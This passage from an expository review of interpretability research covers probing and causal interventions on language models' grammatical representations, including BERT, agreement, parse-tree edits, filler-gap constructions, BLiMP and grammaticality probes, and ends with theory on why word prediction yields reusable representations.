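In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, BERT predicted it correctly 57.0% of the time. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss of part-of-speech information affected grammatical words most. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "rotate" instead of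 "and", and "final" instead of "a".

Removing a property from earlier layers also helps show where it matters. With the word hidden, removing parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could identify them accurately only near the top. With the word visible, the damage peaked at layer 11, although probes did well at every layer. A probe may therefore do best at a different layer from the one where the information matters most. Later layers could also rebuild information removed from an earlier one. With the word visible, removing parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

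### Changing singular to plural

Removing information about number leaves the network with a noun that is neither singular nor plural, a state it may never produce on its own. A less disruptive test changes the value instead, for example from singular to plural. Most such experiments have used subject–verb agreement, because the network can't choose between "goes" and "go" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" without information about the subject's number.

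Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a two-layer LSTM language model in *Under the Hood*. Their probes showed that when the model gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one, the information about number was often already wrong at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. So they stopped the model just after the subject, used a probe to predict the verb's number, and changed the hidden state slightly to bring that prediction closer to the right answer. Then they let the model continue. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the correction "suggests" was clearly more probable. The probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

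The correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. These gains amount to only about three of the 41 ordinary sentences and about 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. They show that the direction the probe found at the subject still affects the choice of verb several words later. They are not evidence of a better model, because the correction used the right answer.

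The result also bears on what it means to represent something. Millière summarises a proposal by Harding (2023) that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Probes test the first condition, and removing the information tests the second. Giulianelli and colleagues' experiment is relevant to the third, because the model did better when they corrected a state that encoded the wrong grammatical number.

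In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used repeated projection to trace number through BERT. They removed it either from the subject's vector or from the vector at the blank where the verb belongs. Removing it from the subject's vector harmed agreement only up to layer 8, and removing it at the blank harmed agreement only after layer 9. BERT therefore seems to move the information from the subject to the verb's position in the first eight layers.

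The effect of the removal depended on which directions the researchers removed. Removing directions that a probe had learned from verbs did no harm at the subject, and neither did removing directions learned from nouns at the blank. BERT evidently encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Yet a single linear probe trained on both had decoded number almost perfectly from each. Removing that probe's directions had an effect at the subject but little effect at the blank. A probe can thus find one pattern that covers two word classes even when the network uses a separate pattern for each.

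They also blocked self-attention to see how the information travels. Stopping the blank from drawing directly on the subject's vector lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, even when they did so in many layers. Stopping every word from drawing on it lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reaches the blank through other words. Blocking attention in any single layer had almost no effect, so testing only single layers would have wrongly suggested that attention to the subject doesn't matter.

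### Changing the parse tree

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested whether BERT uses parse trees. Their test sentences were ambiguous, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the woman saw both, the missing word is "were". If "the dog" starts a new clause, it is "was". The researchers trained probes like Hewitt and Manning's on BERT's vectors. They then held the probe fixed and adjusted the ambiguous sentence's vectors step by step until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. Finally, they passed the edited vectors, called counterfactual embeddings, through BERT's remaining layers.

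At layers 4 to 21 of the 24, edits based on a three-layer version of the distance probe made plural verbs more likely when they moved the vectors towards the "were" tree than towards the "was" tree. Edits based on the depth probe had no consistent effect. None of the probes worked on a BERT model further trained to answer questions. Given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", that model's answer to "Who was desperate?" hardly depended on which tree the researchers had put into the vectors. They suggested that the model might not use syntax, but noted that their results couldn't prove this.

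A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found another explanation, which is that a network may store the same information twice. This happens in the example with "keys" and "key", where both the direction $(3, 4, 0)$ and the third number indicate the plural. If the probe uses one copy and the later layers use the other, an edit based on the probe will change the probe's output but not the network's. The researchers estimated how much each half of BERT's vectors reveals about a word's depth in the tree. In the question-answering model, the first half provided 2.7 units of information, the second half 2.8, and the whole vector 2.8, so nearly all of this information was present in both halves.

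They then trained probes with a random part of each vector hidden, so that the probes had to learn to use every copy of the information. Edits based on these dropout probes changed the question-answering model's answers in the expected direction, which overturned the earlier null result. Edits towards the correct tree also improved its answers to questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The dropout probes were a better guide to what the network uses, although they were slightly worse than ordinary probes at predicting trees, the usual measure of a probe's quality.

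Two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, still did not respond, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that these models may not use syntax. That conclusion is less secure because both models gave the same answer to every item in the test of ambiguous sentences, so a small change in their states would have been hard to see. In a second test, one of them was already 99% accurate, so a correct tree had little room to improve its score.

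Positive results can also mislead, because an optimiser free to change all 768 numbers can produce a vector unlike any the network would compute. The network's response to such a vector may reveal little about normal processing. Tucker and colleagues suspect this happened when they pushed the edits furthest, because the improvement in answers then shrank for the probes trained with the most input hidden. Using only ambiguous sentences and their two valid trees reduces the risk, since the target is at least a reading that the sentence allows.

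### Swapping states between sentences

Another way to keep the edited state realistic is to take the new value from a real sentence, a method called an interchange intervention. The earlier patching experiment on clause types replaced a verb's whole vector, while Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, replaced only a vector's component along one direction.

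They studied sentences in which a word or phrase, the filler, stands in for something missing later. In "I know who the man liked", "who" fills the role of the missing object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so an object such as "him" has to follow. Linguists have long held that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this mechanism. The researchers built matched pairs for seven constructions, and the table shows five of them.

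| Construction | With a filler | Next word | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Main question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
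| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |

Suppose the model has processed both embedded questions up to "liked". Let $b$ be its vector for "liked" in the sentence without a filler, and $s$ the vector for the same word in the sentence with one. The researchers then replace $b$ with

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a,$$

where $a$ is a direction of length 1. If $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $s = (5, 0)$, then $b \cdot a = 2$ and $s \cdot a = 3$. The formula adds $1 \times a$, which gives $b' = (2.6, 1.8)$. The new vector has the same value along $a$ as $s$ and is unchanged at right angles to it. The model then continues from $b'$. If $a$ carries the information about the filler, the model should now predict a full stop instead of "him".

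The researchers kept the model frozen and trained a separate direction $a$ for each layer and word position to produce this change in the model's predictions. Wherever the swap succeeds, the direction must therefore affect the output. A probe is trained to predict a label instead, so one trained on the same vectors might well find a different direction.

In the main test, a direction learned from some constructions also worked on one left out of training, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At every word position from the filler to the verb, the effect was clearly larger on single-clause sentences of the left-out construction than on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other contrasted "ran" with "liked", which also changes the next word from a full stop to "him" but involves no filler. Transfer to this second control was weak, so the directions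 did more than raise the probability of a full stop.

The similarity was far from complete. Some sentences were about people ("who") and others about things ("what"), a difference that doesn't matter in the usual grammatical account. The table gives the effects implied by the researchers' regression for the smallest model. They are log odds ratios, and a higher value means a stronger shift towards the expected next word.

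| Construction in training? | Same kind of filler (person or thing)? | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| No | Yes | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Yes | No | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| No | No | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the filler, switching between people and things weakened the effect more than switching to a new construction did. The direction there probably reflects the particular word "who" or "what" as much as any general notion of a filler. At the verb, the construction hardly mattered, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism. The remaining difference between people and things may come partly from the expected next word, "him" for people and "it" for things.

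Constructions also differed in how well their directions worked on others and how strongly they responded to directions learned elsewhere. Pseudo-clefts, which are rare, responded strongly to other constructions' directions. Embedded questions responded little, but their own directions worked on several other constructions. Directions transferred poorly both to and from relative clauses, although these were the most common of the constructions in a sample of web text. Boguraev and colleagues propose that a model learns a separate mechanism for common constructions and reuses it for rare ones that resemble them. Relative clauses would then share little with the other constructions because only relative clauses attach to a noun. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of constructions, and the researchers had to explain the exceptions afterwards.

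Transfer was also weak between simple sentences and those with an extra clause, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions from simple sentences worked up to "nurse", where the model has not yet received any words that distinguish the two kinds of sentence. Their effect dropped at "said", then gradually recovered and was clear again at "liked", where the model can finally connect "who" to the missing object.

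## Do probe scores agree with how the model handles grammar?

Probe scores often disagree with how well a model handles grammar. Across 32 language models, the share of a parse tree that a probe recovered barely predicted how well the model told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Probes trained directly on grammaticality do much better, and on some constructions they beat the model's own sentence probabilities. Claims that a model encodes far more grammar than its answers show are less certain, because the size of that gap depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

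### Sentences that differ in one detail

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so the test needs no probe and no instructions. For a decoder, the logarithm of a sentence's probability is a sum over its words:

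$$\log P(S) = \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The first three words of the two sentences are the same, so their terms cancel. If the model gives "themselves" a probability of 0.03 as the fourth word and "itself" 0.002, it passes, unless the probabilities of the full stop reverse the order. An encoder uses the words on both sides of a given word, so researchers hide each word in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the encoder gives to the hidden words.

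Matching the sentences removes most other influences on probability, such as length and rare words, which can easily outweigh grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". This sentence is ungrammatical, but it is short and its mistake is common, so it is almost certainly more probable than a long grammatical sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole.

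BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set tests one grammatical contrast. A program generated the pairs from templates. The sets belong to 13 broader phenomena, including subject–verb agreement, irregular verb forms, and agreement between a pronoun like "themselves" and the word it refers to. Random guessing would get about 50% of the pairs right.

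### Tree scores against BLiMP scores

If tree probes measure a model's knowledge of syntax, models with higher tree scores should do better on BLiMP. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 21 decoders, seven encoders and four models that combine the two, none with more than eight billion parameters. They trained three probes on each model, using newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank:

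- The structural probe matches distances between word vectors to distances in the tree.
- The orthogonal structural probe does the same, but it can only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each axis.
- The head-word probe picks each word's head, so its score also counts the direction of the links.

They chose layers by how well the probes scored on newspaper text, then applied the probes to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair. Each model had a tree score $x$ and a BLiMP accuracy $y$, and they fitted the line $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$ to the 32 points.

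| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | $p$ | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a tree score ten points higher tended to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If the two scores were unrelated, a slope at least that far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. Adjusted $R^2$, which is at most 5% here, is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains, minus a correction for fitting the line. This correction can make it negative.

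Agarwal and colleagues then tested the 13 phenomena separately, correcting for the number of tests. Only pronoun agreement gave a significant result, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal one. The head-word probe's result for pronoun agreement was not significant. For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a parse tree to help, all three slopes were slightly negative.

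A model with better vectors in general could score well on both the tree probe and BLiMP, even if syntax played no part in either score. To check for this, the researchers trained a control probe on word similarity instead of sentence structure. The probe takes the network's vectors for two words in a sentence with the same part of speech, such as two singular nouns, and predicts the distance between the words' static GloVe vectors. Those distances contain no information about the tree, so if the control probe's scores also predict BLiMP scores, the tree probe's success at predicting them is weak evidence about syntax.

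The control probe did predict one phenomenon, irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken", with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299, slightly higher than the structural probe's value for pronouns. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that isolated correlations of this size can arise without any syntax, and that the pronoun result is probably spurious.

This weakens the pronoun result only indirectly. The control probe did not predict pronoun agreement, and adding it to the regression changed the structural probe's slope only from 0.165 to 0.168. The control probe may have succeeded on irregular forms because choosing between "broke" and "broken" depends on knowledge of particular words, which GloVe distances partly reflect. A better reason to doubt the pronoun result is that recent models are close to perfect on pronoun agreement. The six in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*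 all score 98% or 99%, so the correlation probably depends on a few weak models.

A tree score also averages over every link in a sentence, while a minimal pair usually depends on one. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the link that matters joins "prints" to "aggravate". For each pair in four difficult BLiMP sets, the researchers checked whether the probe found the link that mattered and whether the model passed. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model agreed on only 40–60% of pairs for most models. If each were right 60% of the time, independently of the other, they would agree on 52%.

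They also compared sentences within each model. Only eight of the 67 sets had five or more models whose tree scores were significantly higher on the pairs they passed than on the pairs they failed.

### How much the null result rules out

The data from Agarwal and colleagues are less decisive than their claim that tree probes do not predict performance on these tests at all. For the structural probe, the reported slope and $p$ value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a model ten points better on trees might still score three points better on BLiMP on average. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.4 would fail to reach significance more than a third of the time. Several of the models are also different sizes of the same design, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases.

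Problems with the measurements may have hidden a relationship between probe scores and how the model handles grammar. Three of the encoders are versions of ELECTRA, which was trained to spot replaced words rather than predict missing ones, so their sentence scores may not be comparable with those of the other encoders. The trees treated as correct came from an automatic parser rather than annotators. The probes were also trained on newspaper text and then applied to sentences built from templates, although Agarwal and colleagues report that tree scores on the two were in a similar range.

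Comparing scores across models can't establish whether an individual model uses its parse trees. Every model might use them to the same extent, with BLiMP scores differing for another reason, such as how many irregular verbs were in the training data. The interventions on subject number, which changed a model's choice of verb, are better evidence about use, and this study does not contradict them. It does give reason not to assume that models with higher tree scores handle grammar better. Whether they do among much larger models is unknown.

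### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave?

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call the first pattern object control and the second subject control. A model that always picks the noun nearest to "to leave" as the one who should leave gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used this contrast to compare seven models' answers with what a probe can recover. They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and measured the choice between the two people in three ways. First they asked the model, with a question ("Who is understood to leave early?") or by offering two paraphrases, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Then, without a prompt, they applied the model's own output layer to its vectors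 at each earlier layer to see which name scored higher. Finally they trained linear probes on the vectors of the two names and of the verb "leave", testing each probe on the one sentence left out of its training. The first three columns of figures cover all 48 sentences, and the last two cover only the subject-control sentences.

| Model | Answers | Output layer | Probe | Probe, subject control | Same, with unseen main verbs |
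|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 15.3% |

In every model, the probe did at least as well as the output layer, which did at least as well as the model's answers. The gap was most striking when Qwen3-14B chose between paraphrases. The probe scored 1.000 on both object and subject control, while the model scored 0.958 on object control and only 0.583 (14 of 24 sentences) on subject control. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who leaves but defaults to the nearest noun when it answers.

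The method produces part of this ordering, because it averages the model's answers over two kinds of prompt but takes the probe's best score from any layer and any combination of words. For Qwen3-14B, that means choosing the best of 200 probes. If 200 probes guessed at random and independently on 24 sentences, the best would typically get about 18 right. Choosing the best probe therefore can't explain a perfect score, but it can create some gap between the probe's score and the model's answers even when there is no real difference.

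Which person leaves depends on the main verb, so a probe can also succeed just by learning that "promised" goes with the first name. Lu and colleagues checked for this by leaving every sentence with a given main verb out of the training data. The probe on Qwen3-14B still worked, even for German, where all eight subject-control sentences use the same verb. In all six smaller models, accuracy on subject control fell to 50% or less, so their probes had mostly learned which verb was in the sentence, not who leaves. Even Qwen3-14B's probe may have found a group of verbs with similar meanings rather than a link between "leave" and "John".

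Qwen3-14B is the one good case left, and its gap mostly disappears when the question is fairer. When Lu and colleagues presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results, the model got 93.8% or 95.8% of the subject-control sentences right, depending on the form of the question. They cite this test as ruling out bias towards one option, but the figures they discuss come from the smallest instruction-tuned model, which stayed near 50%. Qwen3-14B's low score of 0.583 seems to reflect the prompt more than any failure to use grammar.

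The nearest-noun explanation also conflicts with the results for Qwen3-0.6B before instruction tuning. The model answered questions correctly for 70.8% of the subject-control sentences but only 37.5% of the object-control ones, and a preference for the nearest noun would produce the opposite pattern. With 24 sentences of each type, a difference of two or three answers moves a score by about ten points, so much of the variation between models and prompts may be noise.

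### The choice of output measure

A model's grammatical behaviour has no single score either. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests models' grammar both by measuring their probabilities directly and by asking them in a prompt. For Gemma 3 base models, on the languages with the most training data, prompting scored 0.473 lower than direct measurement at one billion parameters, but only 0.070 lower at 27 billion. Two behavioural tests of a small model can therefore disagree widely, even before either is compared with a probe.

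The same problem affects studies of factual knowledge. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's vectors for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used this direction to choose answers to new questions. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this method was 61.1% accurate on school science questions, compared with 41.0% for choosing the answer text to which the model assigned the highest probability.

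That gap may partly reflect the choice of output measure. The probability of an answer's wording also depends on how common that wording is, so it can understate what the model's output contains, much as using only one order of options did for Qwen3-14B. This affects minimal pairs less because the two sentences are very similar.

The opposite risk is that the probe uses clues in the text that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of a model's written answers predicted whether they were correct at least as well as probes on its hidden states did. To remove such clues, the researchers had models judge statements about where an ant ends up after walking across a grid, so that nothing in a statement alone showed whether it was true. On short walks, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output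 0.59. On walks too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can therefore contain more information than the output shows, but in this test the difference was modest and appeared only when the model could partly solve the task.

### Probing for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 trained probes on grammaticality instead of trees. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* used no human labels. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies, using the vector of the last token, usually a full stop. They then tested it on sentences with much subtler errors.

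Across six base models with one to nine billion parameters, the probe got roughly 80–88% of BLiMP pairs right, compared with 75–80% for average probability per word. The probe's advantage varied widely between phenomena. The table gives the range over the six models.

| What the pair tests | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context | 67–72% | 80–91% |
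| Which subjects and objects a verb allows | 65–73% | 79–85% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88% | 88–97% |
| Pronoun agreement ("themselves", "itself") | 98–99% | 90–98% |
| Leaving out repeated words | 82–89% | 71–78% |

In the last two rows, the probe did worse than sentence probability in all six models, so it is not simply a better test of grammar. The comparison also favours the probe, because it had tens of thousands of labelled examples and a choice of layer, and sentence probability had neither.

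The probe's advantage over probability is largest when the sentences are not matched. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence from BLiMP scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 71–79% of the time with the probe, but only about 58–62% of the time with probability, because differences in length and vocabulary no longer cancel. Probability did better than the probe on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible. A probe that only detected odd sentences should have done well on these pairs too.

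Probe scores and probabilities were only moderately correlated, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, and giving the probe the sentence's probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance. However, a second probe could recover more than half of the variation in probability from the same vectors, so the grammaticality probe may already have been using any useful information about probability. These results therefore don't show that grammaticality is independent of probability.

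Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a much simpler probe, with little capacity to learn anything of its own. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones and took the difference between the two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{gram}} - \mu_{\text{ungram}}.$$

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if the sentence's centred vector $x$ points towards the grammatical average, that is, if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful on a BLiMP set if it did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points.

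They first built $\theta$ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook. It succeeded on 13% of BLiMP sets in the smallest of 25 models, with 14 million parameters, and on 94% in the largest, Qwen3-14B. On matched pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 points worse than probability in some models and up to 6.9 points better in others, and it tended to compare better in larger models. Both studies found that probes can beat probability, but with this simpler method the advantage appears only in larger models.

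Li and Kim tested how well the direction generalizes by building it from one BLiMP set and applying it to another, for all 1,600 combinations of 40 sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of the combinations succeeded. Excluding combinations of sets from the same phenomenon lowered the average success rate across models by only 2.2 percentage points, so a direction learned from subject–verb agreement can help detect a misplaced "ever". As one would hope, the direction gives no signal just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical.

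However, a probe can succeed on this measure without high accuracy. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The direction is general, but it separates the two kinds of sentence only roughly. Accuracy at the end of the sentence was also 6.6 points higher on average within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so part of the signal is tied to particular errors.

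To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim built $\theta$ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. This is stronger evidence against reliance on probability than a weak correlation would be, because the design makes the shortcut give wrong answers instead of measuring how often the probe might have used it.

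A subtler shortcut is still possible. A grammatical error usually makes one particular word surprising, whatever the probability of the whole sentence, and later vectors might simply record that something unexpected happened. If so, directions for grammaticality should also work on implausible and false sentences, which should be surprising too. But they succeeded on only 11% of the datasets that contrasted properties like these. Across the 25 models, they succeeded 56% of the time when transferred from one grammatical phenomenon to another. Removing the directions for the other properties from $\theta$ also made little difference to its success.

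English directions also work in other languages, though unevenly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, the English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B got 75% of Chinese minimal pairs right, compared with 62% for probability, but on Dutch pairs probability did better than the probe in all four models tested. Li and Kim found that replacing a direction from the same language with an English one reduced success only slightly in the Llama models but greatly in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B.

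These results are compatible with the finding that tree scores don't predict BLiMP scores. A grammaticality probe learns the distinction that BLiMP tests, whereas a tree probe learns something that should help in making that distinction. Li and Kim note that the two have yet to be connected. In traditional grammar, a sentence is ungrammatical because no permitted structure fits it, so one could test whether tree probes also fail on ungrammatical sentences.

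## Why would a representation learned for one task help with another?

A representation learned for one task can help with another if both tasks depend on the same features of the input. The network already computes those features, so the new task needs only enough examples to learn how to combine them. Predicting words is a good first task because it rewards a network for encoding which words are alike and, at least to some extent, how they relate grammatically. Researchers have proved versions of several of these claims, but under assumptions that real language models only partly meet. The theory also gives no reason to expect transfer for a property that never affects which words appear.

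### How prediction brings similar words together

Early language models relied on counts of short word sequences. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues argued that such counts ignore similarity between words (*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, 2003). Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also raise the probability a model assigns to "A dog was running in a room", because the corresponding words have similar meanings and grammatical roles.

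Bengio and colleagues' network learned a vector for each word and computed its predictions from those vectors. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, what the network learns about the words around "cat" carries over to "dog". The sentences "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room" differ in six places, so mixing their words gives $2^6 = 64$ sentences. If the words in each pair have similar vectors, training on one of these sentences also makes the other 63 more probable.

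In a simple model, words with the same contexts must end up with exactly the same vector. Suppose a model predicts which context word $c$ appears near a word $w$:

$$\log p(c \mid w) = v_w \cdot u_c - \log Z_w.$$

Here $v_w$ is the vector for $w$, $u_c$ is the vector for $c$, and $Z_w$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $w$ be "sofa" and $w'$ be "couch", and suppose both give every context word the same probability. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

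$$(v_w - v_{w'}) \cdot u_c = \log Z_w - \log Z_{w'}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every context word. Subtracting the equation for another context word $c'$ therefore leaves

$$(v_w - v_{w'}) \cdot (u_c - u_{c'}) = 0.$$

The difference between the vectors for "sofa" and "couch" is at right angles to every difference between context vectors. If the context differences span the space, meaning that some combination of them reaches any point in it, only the zero vector is at right angles to them all, so the two words have the same vector.

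A counterexample in *All or None* (2024) shows why the differences have to span the space. The three words its model can predict have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which differ only in their second number. If "sofa" has the vector $(a,b)$, the three scores are $a$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so $a$ has no effect. The model would make the same predictions for "sofa" and "couch" even if their vectors were $(3, 0.5)$ and $(-7, 0.5)$.

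Word2vec is trained slightly differently, but Levy and Goldberg argued in 2014 that the effect is much the same. They analysed a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Each cell holds the pair's pointwise mutual information, $\log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$, which is high if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Word2vec implicitly factorises this table by finding short vectors whose dot products approximate the cells, up to a constant. Words with similar rows tend to get similar vectors.

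The underlying idea goes back at least to 1954, when the linguist Zellig Harris used the term "free variants" for words that can replace each other in any context. Because only contexts matter here, opposites like "hot" and "cold" can also end up with similar representations.

### What happens when the match is only approximate

Real words never have exactly the same contexts, and a language model predicts in the other direction, from the context to the word. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, deals with both complications. Bayes' rule converts a word's probability in each context into the probability of each context given the word. Wang then compares two words' contexts using the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 if the words have identical contexts and 1 if they never share one. If $D$ is the distance between the two words' output vectors, which the model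 uses to score them as predictions,

$$H \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-B^2D^2/8}} + \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error, $p$ is the frequency of the rarer word, and $B$ is a constant that depends on how widely the context vectors are spread. A matching lower bound has a smaller constant and subtracts the error term. So if prediction is accurate enough, two words have nearby vectors exactly when they have similar contexts.

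The error term severely limits this result. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, it is 0.1 for a word that makes up 1% of the text but 10 for a word that occurs once in a million words. Since $H$ can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about the rarer word.

Wang also trained small transformers on an artificial language of 48 words, divided into 16 groups of three interchangeable words. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference in contexts. Yet even the more accurate networks had a prediction error of about 0.074, which makes the error term about 1.9 for a word of average frequency. The vectors were much better organised than the theorem could guarantee, so the theorem can't fully explain their success.

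Frequency can distort distances between vectors in another way. A model that scores words only by dot products gives two words with the same vector the same probability in every context. If "sofa" is more common than "couch", their vectors must differ to reflect this difference, unless the model has a separate constant for each word.

### Does prediction reward syntax too?

The Stanford NLP Group illustrates why syntax matters with two continuations of "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In one, the chef goes to the next store because there was no food. In the other, the chef stocks up on ingredients and returns to the restaurant. The second is much more likely, but a network that linked "was" to "store" might predict the first.

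Suppose a network without this grammatical information gives each continuation a probability of 0.5, and a network with it gives the right one 0.9. The loss on this choice falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits. This is an incentive to learn the grammar, but only where simpler clues don't already give the answer. A network might prefer the second continuation just because chefs often return to restaurants. The Stanford NLP Group acknowledge that it is unclear what knowledge any given dataset requires.

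The example also leaves a gap. Who lacks food matters only in the next sentence, while training scores the network on one word at a time. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which training can put a feature into the vector at a given position:

- The feature helps predict the very next word, so the error on that word trains the network to compute it. They call this direct learning.
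- The feature helps predict later words, whose vectors draw on this one through attention. They call this pre-caching.
- The feature is useful at other positions. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so it computes the feature here as well. They call this circuit sharing.

To find out which of these matters for syntax, they trained tiny GPT-2-style models on simple children's stories and blocked pre-caching in some of them. The blocked models were much worse at prediction, with an average loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53 for the normal models. Yet probes recovered parts of speech and types of dependency link about equally well from both. The researchers also traced the training signal for these features in the normal models and found that the direct part was much larger than the pre-cached part.

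Simple syntax therefore does seem to be useful for prediction, but mostly for predicting the very next word, rather than a distant one as in the chef example. For instance, the words likely to follow a determiner differ from those likely to follow a verb. The experiment didn't test whole trees or long links like the one from "chef" to "was". Those may well depend on pre-caching, since the blocked models lacked something that would have made them much better at predicting text.

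### Shared features and the number of examples

Similar reasoning applies to tasks outside language. Caruana argued in 1997 for training a network on several related tasks at once, and in 2000 Baxter gave the first general bounds on how much a shared representation helps with a new task. In their 2013 survey of representation learning, Bengio, Courville and Vincent attributed the benefit to factors that several tasks have in common.

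A shared representation can help because it leaves fewer weights to fit. Suppose each input has 1,000 features, but every task depends only on the same 20 weighted sums of them. Without those sums, a single linear task requires fitting 1,000 weights. If earlier tasks have already established the sums, a new task requires fitting only 20. For 100 tasks, separate models need 100,000 weights, while a shared model needs 20,000 for the sums and 2,000 to combine them.

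Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, turned this count into an error bound. Let $d$ be the number of input features, $k$ the number of shared sums, $T$ the number of earlier tasks, $n_1$ the number of examples for each of them and $n_2$ the number for the new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring in units of the noise in the labels, the extra error on the new task is at most about

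$$\frac{dk}{n_1T} + \frac{k}{n_2}.$$

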